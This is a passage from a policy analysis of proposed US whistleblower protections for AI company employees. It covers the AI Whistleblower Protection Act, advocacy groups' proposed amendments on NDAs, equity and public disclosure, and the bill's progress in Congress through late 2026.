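LawAI and AIWI disagree most clearly about NDAs. Bullock and Arnold write that the AWPA "clearly resolves the NDA issue" because nobody can waive its rights by contract. Gitau and colleagues think this helps only people who have already decided to speak. An employee who doesn't know that her NDA is unenforceable, or who fears an expensive lawsuit even if she would win, may never report anything. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 Government Accountability Office report that found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when companies can't enforce them.

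AIWI wants the Act to forbid employers from impeding or discouraging protected reports, including by imposing an agreement that a person could reasonably understand to restrict them. Its model for this change is SEC Rule 21F-17, which the agency can enforce even if the agreement never silenced anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. OpenAI employees relied on the rule in a July 2024 complaint about the company's agreements, but the rule only protects communication with the SEC about possible securities violations.

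AIWI has the better argument here. Bullock and Arnold themselves say that the threat of a lawsuit can deter whistleblowers even when the lawsuit might fail, and Coons's office cites the chilling effect of NDAs as a reason for the bill. LawAI's earlier guide defends the current text on more political grounds, suggesting that making such agreements unenforceable may be less controversial than banning them.

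A ban would also need someone to enforce it. The SEC can look for illegal agreements on its own, but the AWPA relies on complaints from individuals, and employees frightened by an NDA are unlikely to file them. AIWI's proposed fines could help if Congress let the Labor Department impose them for illegal agreements as well as for retaliation.

Even then, a company could probably comply by adding a sentence that exempts protected reports. It could still forbid former employees from criticising it in public, as OpenAI's agreements did.

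### Equity and fines

Much of the pay at frontier AI companies is equity, which employees receive gradually and can sell only at certain times. The AWPA would double a whistleblower's "back pay" but doesn't say whether this includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think a worker could probably recover equity she had already earned, and perhaps equity she was due to receive. But there is little case law, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. Gitau and colleagues would add the words "equity or equity-like compensation" to the remedy.

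They cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose such an engineer loses one year's pay:

| What the court counts | One year's pay | Double back pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and equity | $557,000 | About $1.11 million |
| Cash only | About $240,000–$312,000 | About $480,000–$624,000 |

Uncertainty about one word could therefore cost her roughly $500,000 to $600,000. But even the smaller award would replace 86–112% of her total pay for the year, because the bill doubles the cash. This is hard to reconcile with Gitau and colleagues' statement that a remedy without equity would cover 20–30% of the economic harm. Their figure might be right for someone who loses several years of future equity, but they don't show how they reached it.

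They don't cite a whistleblower law that names equity, and their wording leaves open how a court should value shares in a private company. The wording also wouldn't fully deal with a company that takes back equity an employee has already earned, which is what Kokotajlo faced. Sayidali and colleagues suggest listing equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, which is a better solution to that problem and would work well alongside the other change.

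Gitau and colleagues also expect larger awards to deter companies. They point out that $600,000 means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation, but the same is true of $1.11 million. Fines would be a much stronger deterrent, but the AWPA has none, so a company that retaliates risks only its own legal costs and what it might have to pay the worker.

AIWI's draft would let the Labor Department, after a hearing, fine an individual up to $10,000 per violation and an organisation up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, or 5,000 times the maximum in California. The paper usually cites precedents, but it cites none for a fine based on revenue. The draft also doesn't specify who would receive the money, although Ganz and Koch would ideally give it to the whistleblower.

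### The other amendments

| Subject | Gap in the bill | AIWI's proposal | Precedent cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | No mention of immigration status | Treat withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation; allow the worker to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues | The POWER Act, which is itself only a proposal |
| Timing of punishment | The worker must show that her report contributed to it | Presume retaliation if it comes within 90 days of the report | California's SB 497 |
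| Injunctions | No express provision for early court orders | Allow them once there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred | California's Labor Code; the federal Mine Act |
| Criminal penalties | None | Up to one year in prison for deliberate retaliation, or five if the worker had reported a substantial danger or the offender used or threatened violence | Oklahoma and California law |
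| Refusal and assistance | No protection for refusing an illegal order or helping another whistleblower | Protect both | The law for federal employees |

The visa proposal addresses a serious weakness, since an award several years later does little for someone who has had to leave the country. The lack of injunctions is a smaller gap than it appears, because the aviation procedures already let the Labor Department order reinstatement before a case ends.

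Some of these changes might reduce support for the bill, because they would give companies more reason to fight it. Bullock and Arnold like the AWPA partly because it requires so little of companies, and in mid-2025 they saw no substantial opposition from industry. Under AIWI's version, if a company dismissed a poor performer two months after she made a report, the law would initially presume that the company had retaliated, and it could face a fine of 1% of its revenue.

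The amendments also leave out some of AIWI's other recommendations. The AWPA doesn't require companies to tell employees about their rights, or agencies to acquire the expertise to understand a report, and the amendments wouldn't add either requirement.

A more serious omission is that the AWPA protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, which may not cover disclosing trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives no immunity for reporting dangers that break no law, so a company could argue that an engineer acted unlawfully when she gave the government secret test results about such a danger. Wilson and colleagues proposed closing this gap by extending the immunity to reports of significant risks to the public.

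### Should the law protect going public?

AIWI has taken conflicting positions on whether a whistleblower should be able to go to the press. In its response to the first draft of SB 53, it listed protection for going public among its "critical" recommendations and cited the EU's whistleblowing directive as precedent. Its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* also criticised Newsom's experts for leaving out that protection. But the June 2025 paper by Wilson, Koch and colleagues proposed letting whistleblowers share trade secrets only with oversight bodies, not the public.

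The contradiction is sharpest in July 2026. Ganz and Koch's guide does not recommend protecting public disclosure, but the amendments paper, which they co-wrote and published the same month, proposes it while acknowledging that it has no US precedent. An employee could go public if any one of three conditions applied:

1. She had already reported the problem, inside or outside the company, and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
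2. She reasonably believed that there was an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
3. She reasonably believed that using the normal channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

Perhaps the guide describes what AIWI thinks legislators should normally adopt, and the amendments paper describes what AIWI would like from this bill. AIWI does not explain the difference in either document, so a congressional office that read both could not be sure what it wanted.

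The argument for some protection is fairly strong. Without it, an employee whose warnings are ignored must keep quiet or risk retaliation. Gitau and colleagues also suggest that letting insiders alert the public could be an alternative to heavier regulation. One AI employee in AIWI's survey thought an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a proper channel.

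The third condition is too broad. Fear of retaliation is common among potential whistleblowers, and often reasonable, so many of them could skip the official channels. The 2026 proposal also excludes only classified information, so it could protect an employee who published enough technical detail to help someone else reproduce a dangerous capability. AIWI's response to SB 53 had at least required the public interest to justify any leak of intellectual property.

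## How the federal proposals fared in Congress

The AWPA has made almost no formal progress since Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it that day to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed the referral as the latest action.

The bill has had bipartisan support from the start. According to Senator Chris Coons's office, the other original sponsors were Democrats Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, a tracker page from the American Institute of Physics, lists six Democratic co-sponsors but only one Republican for the House bill, and shows no action after its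 introduction.

Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee has jurisdiction over the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In June 2025, 22 groups therefore wrote to HELP's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Most bills in Congress never leave committee, so the lack of action on this one doesn't show that Cassidy or anyone else opposes it.

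AIWI does not seem to have played a visible part in this early campaign. MacKenzie's *Tech Policy, Civil Society Coalition Endorses AI Whistleblower Bill* names seven of the groups behind the June letter, including the National Whistleblower Center, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology. AIWI is not among them under either of its names, nor is it among the six organisations Coons's office listed as endorsing the bill. In their July 2026 paper, Gitau and colleagues recommend the letter as further reading and direct supporters to the National Whistleblower Center's campaign page. AIWI has mostly contributed advice on the wording.

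### Preemption enters the debate

During 2025 the bill was drawn into a debate about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again in the autumn through the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

On 2 December a coalition of whistleblower advocates responded with a letter, which Transparency International U.S. (2025) published. They supported the AWPA but wrote that whistleblower protections "must never be traded for preemption". Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI safety, privacy or child protection, so overriding state laws would leave nothing in their place. They also accused the companies demanding preemption of consistently opposing federal legislation, but did not say that any company had opposed the AWPA itself. Gitau and colleagues also list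 this letter as further reading, but that does not show that AIWI signed it.

Whistleblower groups had good reason to care about preemption, because suspending SB 53's duties would leave employees with fewer violations to report. The AWPA would partly offset this by protecting employees who warn of danger.

Congress left preemption out of that year's defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking his advisers to draft legislation for a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order could not itself displace state laws, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

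### The amendment to the defence bill

With the AWPA stuck in committee, its sponsors tried to attach it to the next NDAA. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so a measure that gets into the final text is very likely to become law. Grassley and Coons submitted Senate amendment 6115 to the fiscal 2027 bill on 24 June 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). In August, Sayidali and colleagues called its protections "nearly identical" to the AWPA's and thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote.

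That was a reasonable judgement, but the amendment was still unlikely to pass. Congress had to pass the defence bill, but could do so without the amendment. The Record lists more than 200 amendments to the bill from that day. The Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table", which means that senators had filed it and could call it up later, not that they had rejected it.

Sayidali and colleagues also write that the NDAA version "strengthens it further" by covering contractors as well as employees and by providing meaningful remedies. This is confusing because the AWPA already does both, as Koch, Sayidali and Ganz had noted a month earlier. The sentence follows a comparison with SB 53, so they may have meant that the NDAA version improves on California's law, which protects only employees, and in that case the two publications agree.

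The House passed its own defence bill in July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, which suggests that the full Senate had not yet passed one. There appears to have been no vote on amendment 6115.

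The amendment could become law without a separate vote, because negotiators from the two chambers settle the final text of the NDAA and can add measures that neither chamber has debated. But other senators also wanted to use the bill for AI policy. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described one such attempt in September.

### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte has also put whistleblower protections into Section 113 of a much larger bill. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) puts at 269 pages. The draft combines safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on some state AI laws.

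Section 113 largely copies the AWPA's rules on whom the law protects, where they can report and what they can win. The important difference is in what they could report:

| Subject of the report | AWPA | Section 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of federal AI law | Protected | Protected |
| Serious danger that breaks no law | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not in the main definition; possibly protected through a reference to the law for federal employees |
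| Security lapse that exposes AI technology to theft | Protected | No separate protection |
| Breach of state AI law | Not covered | Possibly protected through the same reference |

Section 113 defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or regulations, but it also protects "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees. Those paragraphs cover warnings of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, reports that someone has broken any law, and refusals to obey an illegal order.

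If courts applied these paragraphs to private companies, Obernolte and Trahan would have made several of AIWI's amendments in a single line. The engineer who foresees $500 million in damage from a lawful model would be better off than under the AWPA, because she could warn the government without having to believe that her company had failed to respond.

The engineer's employer would argue that the two paragraphs don't apply to her because Congress wrote them for government employees, so someone at a private company can't make a disclosure "under" them. She could reply that section 113 is about private employment, and that the reference would have almost no effect on the company's reading. Her argument seems stronger, but she would have to make it in court after losing her job. Obernolte and Trahan could avoid the problem by writing the danger standard directly into section 113. They could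 also add national security, which the AWPA mentions but the two paragraphs don't.

The rest of the draft would give employees more violations to report. Few federal laws deal specifically with AI safety, so the AWPA's protection for reports of federal violations may be of little use at present. Obernolte and Trahan would add transparency rules for companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $50 million. Companies above $500 million would also need regular independent audits. An employee who saw her company mislead the government about audit results could then report a clear breach of federal law.

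### Who would protect the auditors?

Under the draft, large developers would have to hire licensed audit organisations and give them access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The auditors would be among the outsiders best placed to notice a company hiding a problem, but section 113 would do little to protect them from that company.

It keeps the AWPA's narrow definition of an employer. If an auditor reported a lab, and the lab demanded that her audit firm take her off the job, she could probably sue only the firm, which pays her. Gitau and colleagues' broader definition would fit this case well.

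The draft does give auditors another way to raise the most serious problems. If an audit organisation finds that a lab's failure to comply with the audit rules poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Attorney General within seven days. But this duty belongs to the organisation, which may hope that the lab will hire it again. An auditor whose managers decided that a risk was not imminent would still have to rely on section 113.

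### What would happen to state laws?

Section 121 of the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States could still apply general laws and regulate what happens once a company deploys a model.

This would leave section 1102.5 of the Labor Code in place for whistleblowers in California, because it is a general law. But many of the SB 53 duties that make it useful to AI employees concern work done before a model's release. An engineer who saw her company skip a safety test it had promised to run might no longer have a breach of state law to report, and would need to find a breach of the new federal rules instead.

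The effect on section 1107.1, the part of SB 53 that protects employees who warn of catastrophic risk, is less clear. A company could argue that the section is part of a law about developing frontier models. California could answer that a ban on punishing employees regulates employment, and that the state can enforce it without telling anyone how to build a model. California seems to have the better case, but an employee deciding whether to speak up could not be sure that the state would win.

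State rules on internal deployment, Koch's favourite example of a risk that outsiders can't see, might also survive. For preemption, the draft defines deploying a model as making it "available for use", without saying that the user must be outside the company. Elsewhere in the draft, deployment requires a third party.

The block on state laws and the federal transparency and audit rules would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. Section 113 has no expiry date. If Congress let the rest lapse, whistleblowers would keep their federal protection and states could regulate again, which would be a fairly good result for AIWI. It would be worse if a later Congress renewed the block but not the federal rules. Employees would then have few AI-specific violations to report, state or federal, and the uncertain reference to dangers in section 113 would matter a great deal.

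### AIWI's qualified support

Sayidali and colleagues describe the AWPA, the NDAA amendment and, "to an extent", the Great American AI Act as substantial steps forward. They don't explain the qualification, but the most likely reason is that section 113 protects people who report dangers that break no law only through a cross-reference, while they call this protection the AWPA's defining feature.

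They do not discuss preemption in the article, a notable omission. A month earlier, Gitau and colleagues had asked Congress to protect people who report breaches of state AI law, and section 121 would suspend some of the laws they had in mind. AIWI could coherently support section 113 and oppose section 121, but a congressional office could not tell from the article whether it does.

Members of the December 2025 coalition complained that nobody was pairing preemption with strong federal protections. Obernolte and Trahan's draft pairs it with audits, transparency rules and whistleblower rights, so part of that complaint no longer holds. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's criticism that the draft does too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI".

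For whistleblowers alone, the trade might be worthwhile. An AI engineer in a state that protects only reports of illegal conduct would gain a federal claim with double back pay, and perhaps the right to warn about dangers that break no law. A Californian might lose some grounds for reporting but would gain better remedies, and contractors there would gain much more. The stronger objection is that states would lose three years in which to respond to new risks from AI development, and better whistleblower protection doesn't make up for that. AIWI would do better to press for section 113 as a separate measure, which is roughly what the AWPA already is.

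### The position in December 2026

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses, including the AWPA and its House companion. Amendment 6115 will survive only if its text is in the final defence bill. Obernolte and Trahan can bring their draft back in the new Congress, but it would have to start from the beginning.

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of competing AI bills in the two chambers by September. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Neither proposal is primarily about whistleblowers, though a broad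 framework could include whistleblower protections, as the Great American AI Act does.

If the AWPA lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it will need a new number, a new committee referral and new co-sponsors. The sponsors could also change the text before reintroducing it, so this would be a convenient time for AIWI to ask them to delete "failure to appropriately respond". They could leave the words out without a committee having to vote on an amendment.
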